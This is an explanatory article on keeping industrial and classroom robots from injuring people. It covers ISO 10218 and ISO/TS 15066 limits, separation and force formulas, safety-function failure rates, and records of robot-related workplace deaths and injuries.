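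Consent can make an act acceptable without making the injury any smaller. A surgeon's incision damages the body, but the patient has agreed to it. Hutler and colleagues want a surgical robot to allow the incision but still avoid nicking an artery. A worker could similarly agree to light contact with the arm, though he may agree to more than he would like if he needs the job. A visitor has not agreed to anything, and the scanner cannot tell visitors from workers, so the safest solution is to set one limit that would be acceptable for someone who has not consented. An eight-year-old cannot give meaningful consent to the arithmetic robot, so her parents and the school have to decide for her.

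### Three conditions for an obvious wrong

Some acts count as harm whichever baseline we choose. A door that crushes a worker's hand leaves him worse off than he was before, than he would have been, and than he had a right to be. Designers can start with acts like this and leave the disputed ones for later. For a given robot, a wrong is obvious enough to build in a constraint against it if it meets three conditions:

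- **Agreement:** nearly everyone agrees that the act is wrong.
- **Detection:** the robot can detect the situation in which it would commit the act.
- **Cost:** avoiding the act does no comparable harm.

Hitting a worker meets all three. Nobody defends it, and stopping the arm usually loses a few seconds of production. The scanner cannot distinguish a worker from a trolley, but it can detect that something is there, which covers every case of a worker being too close. This works because an unnecessary stop does little harm, and the scanner would not be good enough if every such stop injured somebody.

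Recording a private conversation also passes once the designers reword the prohibition as "Never store sound," which covers private conversations along with everything else. The arithmetic robot cannot judge whether two children are talking privately, but its software can always determine whether it is storing sound. The robot can still process a spoken answer and then discard the sound. The teacher cannot play back a disputed answer, but this is a small loss.

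Humiliating a pupil seems to meet the agreement condition, because nobody is in favour of it, but people may disagree about whether a remark such as "You got this one right last week" is humiliating. That depends on the child and on who is listening, and the robot cannot detect the difference. A broader condition, like the one the designers used for the arm, would not work either. A robot that avoided every remark that might humiliate someone could never tell a child that an answer was wrong, so it would not be teaching her. The designers can instead ban particular acts that the robot controls completely, such as announcing a score aloud.

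The case of a child who is about to fall is different, because the wrong would be a failure to act. Sharkey notes that a robot minding children would have to decide when to stop them from doing something. Most people would want an adult to grab a child who was toppling off a chair, but having a robot do it fails on detection and on the risk of injury. The robot would have to predict the fall from a camera image in a fraction of a second, and children lean, jump and climb all day without falling. It would also need motors strong enough to hold a child, and these could injure her even when the prediction was right.

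A wrong that fails these conditions can still be serious. If a robot's job gives it many chances to commit a wrong it cannot detect, a person has to supervise the robot closely or do the job instead. A better sensor can add an act to the list of obvious wrongs, and a change of job can remove one.

### From one sentence to a specification

"The arm must not injure a worker" meets the three conditions, but a programmer can't use it until engineers replace each vague word with something the arm can measure or do.

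They can start by identifying the part of the body at risk, because a force that bruises a forearm could do far more damage to an eye. While the arm holds a door against the hinges, the worker's hands and forearms are most at risk because they could get caught between the door and the car body. Next they need a measurable substitute for injury. The arm cannot measure pain or broken bones, but its wrist sensor can measure how hard the door is pressing. Then they need a limit on that force, such as 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a ten-kilogram sack. This figure is only an example, and safety standards give real limits for different parts of the body. Finally, they have to specify what the arm does when the force reaches the limit.

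The sentence then becomes: "While the arm is placing or holding a door, the force at the wrist must not exceed 100 newtons. If it reaches 100 newtons, the arm must stop pushing, back away five centimetres, keep hold of the door, and stay still until a worker restarts it."

Writing it this way exposes a problem that the original sentence hid. The door is supposed to press against the hinges, and the wrist sensor cannot distinguish a hinge from a hand. The engineers therefore have to check whether the arm can fit a door using less than 100 newtons and, if it can't, find another way to keep hands out of the gap.

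This rule does not protect the worker's head or feet, so the specification needs more lines. The figures below are again invented.

| Body part and danger | What the arm measures | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand or forearm, caught between door and car body | Force at the wrist | 100 newtons | Stop pushing, back away 5 cm, keep hold of the door, wait for a restart |
| Head or chest, struck by a moving door | Distance from the door to the nearest object near the floor | 1.5 metres | Stop, keep hold of the door, wait until the area is clear |
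| Foot, under a falling door | Suction in the gripper | 80% of the normal level | Stop the planned movement and lower the door slowly onto a stand |

The limit in the second row is 1.5 metres, to keep the door half a metre from anyone's head, because the scanner is near the floor and detects feet, and a worker who leans forward can put his head about a metre in front of them. The third row requires a suction gauge, which the arm as described does not have, so the engineers must add one to enforce that limit.

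## How does a car-assembly robot avoid injuring people?

An engineer installing a door-fitting arm takes most of its force and distance limits, and the order in which to do the work, from published safety standards. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 is for the arm's manufacturer, and Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that adds the gripper, writes the program and sets everything up beside the line. ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025.

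Both parts rely on ISO 12100, a standard for all machinery, for the general procedure. Engineers first list the hazards and estimate the risk from each. They then reduce the risks in a fixed order, first through the design, then with guards against the remaining hazards, and last with warnings and training. The measures least likely to fail come first. A rounded edge stays round whatever people do, but they can bypass a guard or ignore their training, as the operator who died in 1984 did.

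### Listing hazards and estimating risks

The integrator works through the hazards task by task, because different tasks expose people to the robot in different ways. The worker with the bolts stands near the door-fitting arm all shift, while the technician who replaces a suction cup puts his face next to the gripper. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions clause by clause and finds that Part 2 has gone from naming ten tasks for the integrator to consider to naming 22, including commissioning, software integration and disposal.

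Robot applications vary too much for anyone to give the integrator a complete list of risks, according to Part 2, as quoted in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026). Two robots may both move small loads, but the risks are different if one is carrying hot metal bolts. Somebody therefore has to draw up a new list for each installation.

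Engineers usually estimate a risk by considering how bad the injury would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. The gap between the door and the car body is dangerous on all three counts, because it can crush a hand, the worker reaches into it every minute, and he may not pull his hand out in time because he is watching the bolts. The arm's swing on the rack side could kill someone, but people go there perhaps twice a week.

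These estimates depend heavily on who makes them. Hamrikova and colleagues cite the criticism that the standards' procedures rest mainly on expert knowledge, brainstorming and checklists. Their own method is to divide the job into steps, examine how each step could deviate from the plan, score the deviations, and plot them on a grid of likelihood against severity. This makes it harder to overlook a step, although people still choose the scores. So far they have demonstrated the method only on a simulated assembly workstation.

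### Designing hazards out

Design changes come first. The engineers could move the rack so the door never passes at head height, or pad the edge of the door while the arm carries it. They could put a mechanical support under the door so the arm no longer has to press it against the hinges while someone's hands are in the gap. They should also remove anything the arm could pin a person against, like the steel post in the 1984 accident.

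The manufacturer is responsible for some of this. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Part 1 now requires the arm to hold a safe position when the power fails, and explicitly covers gravity and stored energy. The integrator has to address the same risks for the door in the gripper.

None of these changes makes a fast, heavy arm harmless, and the plant needs one to lift heavy car doors and keep pace with the line. The engineers therefore have to keep people away from the arm, or slow it down when someone comes close.

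### Fences, light curtains and stops

On the rack side, a fence keeps people out, and an interlock on the gate stops the arm when someone opens it. Closing the gate must not start the arm again, because that person may still be inside. A separate function, the restart interlock, holds the arm still until somebody deliberately resets it. NIOSH described the same danger when it warned that a stopped robot may not remain stopped.

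Roberta Nelson Shea explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that Part 2 requires protection from the risks, but that scanners or light curtains can provide it instead of a fence. She chairs the ISO working group on industrial robot safety and works for the robot maker Universal Robots.

A light curtain is a row of light beams across an opening. The arm stops when someone breaks a beam, but the person keeps moving while it does so, and the curtain therefore has to stand some distance away. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the formula for this distance from another standard, ISO 13855:

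*S* = *KT* + *C*

*K* is the standard's assumed approach speed, 1.6 metres per second for a person walking and 2 for a reaching hand. *T* is the total time the machine takes to stop. *C* allows for how far a hand can get between the beams before it breaks one. For a curtain that detects objects at least *d* millimetres thick, *C* is 8(*d* − 14) millimetres. If the arm takes half a second to stop and *d* is 30, a walking person covers 800 millimetres in that time and *C* is 128 millimetres. The curtain therefore has to stand about 93 centimetres from the nearest point the arm can reach.

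A person triggers an *emergency stop* by pressing a button, while a *protective stop* happens automatically when the gate opens or something breaks a beam. A *normal stop* is for the end of the shift. The new edition counts it as a safety function too, because the arm must not drop its load when it stops. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* adds that a proper normal stop should discourage people from misusing the emergency button.

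Engineers also choose how the arm stops. It can lose power at once, brake under control and then lose power, or brake and keep its motors on while a safety function checks that it stays still. Cutting power at once is the simplest, but a controlled stop puts less strain on the suction cups holding the door. None of these stops frees a person the arm has already trapped, so Part 1 has a section on moving the arm without drive power, and the instruction handbook has to cover this too.

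### Reduced speed while a person programs the arm

Fences don't protect the technician who teaches the arm its path, because he works inside them. He uses a hand-held controller to move the gripper to each position, then records the position. The arm must be able to move while he is there, so the rule that it stands still whenever the gate is open cannot apply.

When a technician works next to the arm in manual mode, other limits replace the usual safeguard. The arm may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and the technician has to hold a three-position switch in its middle position. If he lets go or clenches his hand in fright, the arm stops. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO 10218-1:2025* also describes a mode selector that he can lock, for instance by taking out the key, so that nobody outside can switch the arm to automatic while he is next to it.

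In half a second, a gripper moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 12.5 centimetres, so an alert person has some chance of stepping back, whereas at two metres per second it would travel a metre. The 2025 edition allows a faster manual mode for checking a finished program, but not for production, and the technician still has to hold the switch.

### Speed and separation monitoring

The worker with the bolts shares a space with the moving arm all day. A plant can protect him in two main ways. It can use *speed and separation monitoring*, which keeps the robot far enough from him to stop before they touch, or it can limit the force of any contact.

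Many installations use three zones. In *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), the robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down when he enters the yellow one, and stops when he enters the red one. The engineers need a formula to work out how large the red zone has to be. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, set out the one from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people:

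*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ

*S*ₚ is the smallest distance the installation may allow between the person and any hazardous moving part. *S*ₕ is how far the person moves from the moment the robot should react until it stops. *S*ᵣ is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and *S*ₛ is how far it moves while braking. *C* is again how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it. The last two terms allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

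*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) works through an example calculation for the UR10e, a robot arm from Universal Robots. The arm reacts in 4 milliseconds, and its safety settings limit its speed to 5 metres per second, its stopping time to 100 milliseconds and its stopping distance to 50 millimetres. Nobody measures the person's speed, so the calculation uses 1.6 metres per second.

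| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 m/s × 0.104 s | 166 mm |
| Robot's movement before braking | 5 m/s × 0.004 s | 20 mm |
| Robot's movement while braking | Limit in the settings | 50 mm |
| Error in the robot's position | Limit in the settings | 0.05 mm |
| Total | | 236 mm |

This total leaves out the intrusion distance and the error in the person's position, which depend on the sensor. Adding the 128 millimetres given above for the light curtain would bring it to 364 millimetres.

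The total of 236 millimetres is also optimistic if the arm moves at its top speed of 5 metres per second. An arm that brakes evenly from that speed over a tenth of a second travels 250 millimetres, five times the 50-millimetre stopping distance in the table. To stop within 50 millimetres in that time, it would have to be moving at about 1 metre per second. The settings are therefore separate limits that the arm cannot all reach in one movement. With a stopping distance of 250 millimetres, the total rises to 436 millimetres, before any allowance for the sensor.

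A slower robot can need more space between itself and people. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives a distance of about 80 centimetres for a UR3, a small arm, moving at half a metre per second. Each extra tenth of a second before the robot stops adds 16 centimetres from the person's walking alone. Using a faster sensor can therefore save more floor space than slowing the robot down.

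The formula shows a gap in the specification for the door-fitting arm. The arm stops when the scanner detects feet 1.5 metres from the door, which leaves half a metre between the door and the head of somebody leaning forward. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers that distance in 0.31 seconds. If the arm takes half a second to stop, he can reach the door while it is still moving, even without counting the door's own movement towards him. The engineers have to increase the 1.5-metre limit or shorten the arm's stopping time.

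Increasing the distance at which the arm stops for a person reduces how much work it can do. The worker has to stand next to the car to drive the bolts, so an arm that stops whenever he is within two metres will hang few doors. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes several research systems that track the person's position continuously, so the robot can keep working while someone is only about 0.2 metres away.

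Svarny and colleagues tracked an operator's head, arms and hips with a depth camera. Their robot worked best when it ran at up to 1 metre per second, slowed to 0.42 metres per second when a body part came too close, and stopped only if the operator's head came within a set distance. The software ignored any body part detected with a confidence below 0.6, because such detections were often false. This filter may also discard a real person, and the researchers note that their system was not safety-rated. The laser scanner on the door-fitting arm gives far less detail, but it is much easier to test.

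### Power and force limiting

The second method, *power and force limiting*, allows the moving robot to touch a person as long as the contact stays below the limits set for each part of the body. The standard distinguishes *transient* contact, in which the robot bumps someone who can move away, from *quasi-static* contact, in which it presses on a trapped body part, such as a hand between the door and the car.

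Engineers need to know how fast the arm can move without exceeding the force limit. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives this speed by treating the robot and the person as two masses, *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ, with a spring between them that represents the person's flesh. The robot arrives at speed *v* while the person is standing still.

The spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so at that moment both move at *m*ᵣ*v* / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ). If we subtract the kinetic energy they still have from the kinetic energy the robot started with, what is left is

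½*mv*², where *m* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)

Here *m* is the *reduced mass*, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. The missing energy is in the compressed spring. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* holds an energy of *F*² / 2*k*. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within *F*:

*v* = *F* / √(*mk*)

Zanella and colleagues point out that the force peaks at greatest compression, so what happens afterward doesn't matter. ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same formula by assuming that the robot and the person do not bounce apart. The limit doesn't depend on that assumption, which is often false.

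*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the specification's values for the chest. The permitted force is 140 newtons, the stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre (25,000 newtons per metre), and the effective mass is 40 kilograms. When the robot is far heavier than that, the reduced mass is close to 40 kilograms, so

*v* = 140 / √(40 × 25,000) = 140 / 1,000 = 0.14 metres per second.

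The specification permits at least twice the force in contacts shorter than half a second, which doubles the speed to 0.28 metres per second. Robots with light moving parts can go faster. The specification estimates a robot's effective mass as the mass of its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. An arm with 10 kilograms of moving parts and no load therefore has an effective mass of 5 kilograms, and the reduced mass is 4.4 kilograms.

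If the worker has his back against the car, he cannot move away, so his own mass no longer reduces the force. Zanella and colleagues therefore recommend using the robot's whole effective mass in the formula. If the door-fitting arm has 400 kilograms of moving parts and carries a door and gripper weighing 30 kilograms together, its effective mass is 230 kilograms.

| Situation | Mass in the formula | Speed at 140 N | Speed at 280 N |
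|---|---|---|---|
| Very heavy arm, person can move away | 40 kg | 0.14 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Arm with 10 kg of moving parts and no load, person can move away | 4.4 kg | 0.42 m/s | 0.84 m/s |
| Door-fitting arm, person trapped against the car | 230 kg | 0.06 m/s | Not applicable |

Swinging the door three metres from the rack to the car takes the arm 11 seconds at 0.28 metres per second and 51 seconds at the speed that is safe if a person could be trapped. A car arrives every minute, so the slower speed leaves almost no time for anything else. The engineers would probably combine the methods. The arm could swing quickly while the area is clear, stop if somebody approaches, and slow to a safe contact speed only for the last few centimetres.

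The formula is simple, and its inputs are rough. The specification's formula has no separate case for a trapped person; it lowers the permitted force for sustained contact but keeps the same masses. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the estimate of half the moving mass was often too cautious, which slows production. In some postures, however, a robot arm's effective mass is higher than the estimate, so the calculated speed is too fast. The person's mass is also approximate. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms but counts as 2 because the upper arm and shoulder move with it, and a thigh counts as 75 because someone standing on that leg can't pull it back.

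Measurements can correct some of these errors. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compared the formula with measured collisions on two robots. For one position of a UR10e, the specification gave a maximum speed of 0.26 metres per second, and a modified version that accounted for a soft covering on the robot gave 0.35. The modified version was more accurate overall when the robot had such a covering.

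A force within the limit can still injure someone if the contact area is small. Pressure is force divided by area, so 140 newtons from a padded gripper may be tolerable, while the same force from the edge of a steel door cuts the skin. The standard therefore also limits pressure. When the pressure limit is the stricter one, halving the contact area halves both the permitted force and the permitted speed. An arm that was slow enough with only a padded gripper may therefore be too fast once it picks up the door.

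### How much pain is acceptable?

The force limits come largely from a study of pain at the University of Mainz. As Zanella and colleagues describe it, researchers pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Earlier recommendations from German accident-insurance bodies also provided reference measurements and criteria for forces with a low risk of minor injury. Both sources covered slow, sustained pressure. The higher limit for brief contacts is based on separate evidence that tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one.

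Hamrikova and colleagues describe collision tests in which researchers at the German Aerospace Center studied injuries from robots carrying sharp tools, such as a screwdriver and a knife. The researchers used the tools on lamb tissue and artificial skin, and in some experiments had a robot touch a person's arm under controlled conditions. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into the tissue. The researchers observed no injuries when the force and speed limits were switched on. They still concluded that a robot meant to work near people should not carry sharp tools, and that its safety depends on how it is set up.

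These experiments can measure how much pressure starts to hurt and how much breaks the skin, but they can't determine which of these a worker should have to accept. The specification sets its limits near the onset of pain, so it allows accidental bumps that just begin to hurt but not ones that injure. A stricter committee could have banned all contact with a moving robot, or allowed only contact that nobody would find uncomfortable. A more lenient one could have set the limits at the most pain people are willing to tolerate, which some newer studies measure separately.

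The choice of force limit affects production directly because the permitted speed is proportional to the permitted force. Halving the force would double the time the arm spends on every movement near a person. A higher limit saves the company time but exposes workers to harder bumps, so it matters who sets it. Nelson Shea reports that most of the working group's 160 members come from industry, with others from testing laboratories and universities. ISO lists employees and trade unions among those the standard can affect, and notes that they had the opportunity to help draft it. Readers also have to buy the standard. The new edition went on sale to American customers for $244, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

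A single pain limit for each part of the body also doesn't account for differences between people. Some of the 100 volunteers must have felt pain sooner than others, and a worker with a bruised rib may feel it sooner than any of them. The formula doesn't account for repetition either, and a bump that is trivial once a month could be a reason to quit if it happened twenty times a shift. A plant can set a lower limit for contacts that are likely to be frequent, but its line will run slower.

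### What changed in 2025

The earlier edition of ISO 10218 dates from 2011, before robots commonly worked next to people without a fence. According to Nelson Shea, the revision mainly states requirements that careful readers could already infer. Part 1 used to require a few safety functions and now requires more than twenty. They include limits on the arm's stopping time and stopping distance, both of which appear in the separation formula.

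The new edition also divides robots into two classes. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a robot is in Class I if its arm weighs no more than 10 kilograms, pushes with no more than 50 newtons, and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. The safety functions of a Class I robot can meet a lower standard of reliability. Every other robot is in Class II, including the door-fitting arm, which weighs forty times the Class I limit.

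The 2011 edition of the standard did not mention cybersecurity, but manufacturers and integrators now have to assess whether someone could tamper with the robot through a network and, if that could endanger people, prevent it. The arm's contact speed is a number stored in its controller, so someone who changed it from 0.28 to 2.8 would remove the protection without touching the fence or the scanner. The standard therefore calls for checksums, which are short codes calculated from the safety settings, to reveal whether anyone has altered them.

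Most of ISO/TS 15066 is now in Part 2. The force and pressure limits are unchanged. They are in an annex that is formally only informative, although the main text refers to it, while the formula for the separation distance is in a binding annex. Integrators who rely on force limiting must now measure the contact forces on the finished installation. Hartmann and colleagues expect the measuring equipment and paperwork to raise costs even for simple installations, and suspect that some companies will decide not to let people and robots share a workspace.

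The revision also drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains that companies can develop, verify and validate only an *application* as collaborative. The application includes the robot, gripper, workpiece, program and intended use. As the calculation for the chest shows, the same arm may be safe at 0.28 metres per second with a padded gripper in an open space, but unsafe at that speed with a steel door in its grip and a car behind the worker. Zanella and colleagues warn that people who believe a robot is safe by design may not take enough precautions. A company that buys an arm with force sensors and rounded edges still needs a risk assessment for the application.

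### Where the standard applies

ISO 10218 covers workplaces where everyone present is a working adult and the public has no access. It excludes military, medical, underwater and space robots, consumer products, robots that lift or carry people, and service robots that the public can approach. Part 1 also excludes the hazards of a robot moving around, even when its arm is mounted on a mobile platform. This is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a humanoid for a factory.

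The arithmetic robot falls outside the standard's scope both because it provides a service and because it works with eight-year-olds. It might well be weak enough to meet the limits for Class I, but the standard's pain limits are based on adults, and none of its limits cover discouragement.

ISO standards are voluntary, but in the European Union they can have legal weight. When the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission cited both parts of ISO 10218 under the 2006 Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026.

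The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces that directive from 20 January 2027, about four and a half months after the citation. The citation is under the old directive, so a company that plans to sell a robot arm after that date should check whether the Commission has also cited the standard under the new regulation.

### How often may a safety function fail?

Every method so far depends on working sensors and circuits. Designers can't guarantee that these will always work, so they aim to keep the rate of *dangerous failures*, which would leave the arm moving when it should stop, below a set maximum. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, sorts these rates into performance levels from a to e. Level d, the usual level for Class II robots, covers rates between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours.

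Even the higher of these rates sounds very low for a single arm. If it works sixteen hours a day for 250 days a year, it runs for 4,000 hours a year, and the gate circuit would fail dangerously about once in 250 years. A plant with 1,000 such arms accumulates four million hours a year, and the expected number of failures is

1,000 × 4,000 × 0.000001 = 4 a year.

At the lowest failure rate in level d, the plant would expect one failure every two and a half years. These figures are for one safety function on each arm. If every arm depends on five functions that each fail once in a million hours, the plant should expect twenty dangerous failures a year.

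Most of these failures will not hurt anyone. If the gate circuit fails and a technician finds the fault before anybody opens the gate, the circuit only needs a repair. A person can be injured only if they rely on the safety function after it has failed and before anyone notices, and are in the arm's way. Regular testing shortens the time a fault goes unnoticed, so it can matter as much as better parts.

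IBF Solutions lists default levels for particular safety functions. The emergency stop is level c, which allows up to three dangerous failures in a million hours, and the protective stop has a higher level. Designers should not depend on the emergency stop, because somebody has to see the danger and reach the button in time. For the weak robots in Class I, the usual level is b, which allows up to ten dangerous failures in a million hours. A thousand of these robots could have forty dangerous failures a year in each function, which is tolerable only if the robot can do little damage when that function fails.

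Engineers usually reach level d by duplicating safety components. Suppose the gate has two switches, each of which fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and the controller compares them once a day. Both would have to fail within the same day to leave the technician unprotected. If the failures are independent, the rate of this is about 0.00001 × 0.00001 × 24 per hour, or once in 400 million hours. But failures are often not independent. If one failure in fifty has a cause that disables both switches, such as a loose bracket, the rate rises to about once in five million hours, which is back in level d.

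A design fault, or a wrong speed limit that an engineer has copied from one controller to the next, is present in every arm in a plant from the first day. For example, Hamrikova and colleagues describe a 2020 customer notice about three Universal Robots models in which a joint-angle sensor error could cause unexpected movement. The calculation for 1,000 robots doesn't account for such shared faults because it assumes that parts wear out at random, one arm at a time.

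## Do robots built this way still hurt people?

Robots with a single fixed job still kill and injure workers, and in many of the deaths described below the robot was carrying out its program. The failure rates in the safety standards describe parts that break, but accident records also include people who step over a barrier, restart a robot while a colleague is inside the barrier, or bypass a safeguard to finish a repair.

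### What the counts include and leave out

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports at least 41 deaths. Layne searched the short descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each match to check that a robot had played a part. In 32 cases, a robot moving under its own power made direct contact with the person who died. Thirty-four of the robots were stationary, like the door-fitting arm.

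Layne believes the search missed some deaths, because a description that used "manipulator" instead of "robot" might not have matched. It found 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, a difference small enough to be chance.

More people have died since 2017. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the main US regulator of workplace safety, keeps a searchable list of accidents. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include 20 accidents between January 2019 and February 2024, nine of them fatal. One of the nine died of natural causes, so a keyword search can also include deaths that robots didn't cause.

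*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the reports that US employers send to OSHA after severe nonfatal injuries, such as amputations. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, with 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 and mainly broke people's legs and feet. The count excludes injuries too minor to report, and Sanders and colleagues want employers to describe accidents in more detail.

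They also recommend collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet. The scanner on the door-fitting arm can detect a worker's feet but not his finger between the door and the car.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, drawn from government statistics and investigation reports. In 191 of them, machinery caught or crushed part of the operator's body, and another 134 were collisions. Operators most often injured their hands and fingers, in 113 cases. The paper's dates are a little unreliable, since it gives 2007 as the year with the fewest accidents although its data begin in 2009. It also reports that South Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries (a group of mostly wealthy economies), but comparing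 totals means little without the number of robots in each country.

The largest collection of cases comes from Ohio. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the records of the state's insurance system for injured workers. Three reviewers read each of 2,399 possible matches, and 1,076 claims remained. About 85% were for injuries that kept the worker at home for a week or less. Six claims, for permanent total disability, made up about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

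"Robot-related" has a broad meaning in this study. Only 445 of the claims, or 41%, were for people struck or caught by an object or a machine. Others strained their backs lifting robot parts, or tripped. In almost one in five cases, the robot had no power at the time.

Suresh and colleagues classify three quarters of the claims as involving collaborative applications, in which robots work beside people. But the reviewers had to judge this from descriptions of one to three sentences, and in 55% of cases they could not tell whether the robot was in a cage. The claims also go back to 2001, when few robots shared a workspace with people by design.

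Most very large employers in Ohio insure themselves, so their workers are missing from the data. There was one claim for death benefits in 20 years, whereas Layne found six deaths in Ohio between 1992 and 2017. The periods overlap only partly, but the missing workers may explain some of the difference.

The yearly number of claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the period, and claims for injuries that kept people off work for more than a week fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues think that better safety standards may have contributed, but they could not calculate injury rates because they had no reliable employee numbers for many companies. A rate would be the number of injuries divided by the hours people spent near robots. With 51% fewer claims, the rate would have fallen by about 75% if those hours doubled, but hardly changed if they halved because factories closed or cut jobs.

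The other three counts have the same gap. Layne notes that companies worldwide installed about 50,000 industrial robots in 1993 and 400,000 in 2017, so a steady number of American deaths might mean that each robot has become less deadly. But those are not American figures, and a robot behind a fence exposes fewer people than one beside an assembly line. Without hours of exposure, nobody can tell from these counts whether robots are becoming safer or injure people more often than the work they replaced.

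### Repairs and restarts

The counts are more useful for showing what people were doing when they got hurt. Layne found that at least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance. The descriptions of 17 of these deaths specify the work, and in 12 of them somebody was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In South Korea, 43% of accidents happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% happened while the robot was in operation, but Lee and colleagues explain that these involved abnormal tasks, such as removing debris without stopping the robot properly.

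Maintenance usually takes much less time than production. If it made up 5% of the hours that South Korean workers spent near robots (an invented figure), an hour of maintenance would have been about 14 times as dangerous as an hour of other work near them.

People still get hurt partly because a robot that has stopped because of a fault is often only waiting for a signal. Suppose a robot is programmed to pick up a part when a sensor detects it. If dirt covers the sensor, the robot waits. When a technician wipes the sensor, it detects the part, and the robot reaches for the part with the technician in the way. Michigan State University described a death in which a worker was cleaning sensors and handling a connector at a press when the robot arm moved forward and struck him in the back. The gate he used had no interlock, and a fault in the key system let him open it while the robot was still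 in automatic mode.

A laser-guided vehicle killed a warehouse worker in a similar way in 2015. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* explains that the vehicle stops when it detects an obstruction and resumes automatically once the obstruction is gone, unless someone has pressed the emergency stop. Investigators believe the man was under its raised forks, pulling out a piece of plastic. When he removed the plastic, the forks came down.

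Workers are also in danger when a colleague resets a robot without knowing they are inside its enclosure, and a restart interlock does not protect them from this. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes how an 18-year-old went into a robot enclosure in December 2024 to clean a sensor. The sensors at the entrance stopped the robot, as they should have, but a co-worker who did not know he was inside then reset it from the control panel.

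A robot can also endanger someone in the enclosed work area, or cell, next to its own. Michigan State University's *Case 404* concerns a 57-year-old technician on a welding line with three connected cells. She entered the third cell through its interlocked gate and then apparently stepped over a lowered door into the second. The robot in the first cell, which still had power, swung a part into the second cell and crushed her head against a metal fixture. The line's programming should have prevented the robots from the first and third cells from being in the second at the same time, but both were there when she died.

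The usual defence against all these dangers is *lockout*. Whoever goes in cuts the power and puts a personal padlock on the switch, so nobody else can turn it back on. Michigan's regulator issued a citation in Case 404 because the technician had entered without lockout. In another death that Michigan State University investigated, the worker had not put his lock on the gate key, and colleagues found the gate shut and the robot in automatic mode.

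The blame can extend beyond careless individuals. When a worker was killed in 2016 at Ajin USA, a car-parts supplier in Alabama, two supervisors were among the employees who had entered the robot cell to deal with a sensor fault. OSHRC's *Decision and Order*, from the independent US tribunal that hears disputes over OSHA citations, notes that both the law and the company's own written rules required lockout. The machine operator who died was 20 and had worked there for about three months. The tribunal upheld the citations, and the company had to pay $1.3 million in penalties, according to OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023).

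Lockout can also hinder repairs. A robot cannot move without power, and technicians often need to see it move to find a fault or check that they have fixed it.

### A worker checking a repair in 2018

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old American worker went into a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to check the repair. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot accidents, reproduces OSHA's summary of the accident. The worker watched the three robots complete two full cycles, then entered one robot's area during the third. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull.

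OSHA's summary does not name the employer or describe any safeguards. The entrance to that robot's area may have been unguarded, or it may have had a safeguard that failed or that somebody had bypassed. A safeguard may also have covered only the cell's outer gate, with the worker already past it. The installer controls where the safeguards go, and the employer has to keep them working.

The operator knew the worker was there and restarted the robots at the worker's request. The plant needed a way to check repairs without exposing anyone to robots in automatic mode, and the employer was in the best position to provide it. Technicians could have watched through a window or run the robots in the slower manual mode.

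### Ronald Adams at Stellantis in 2025

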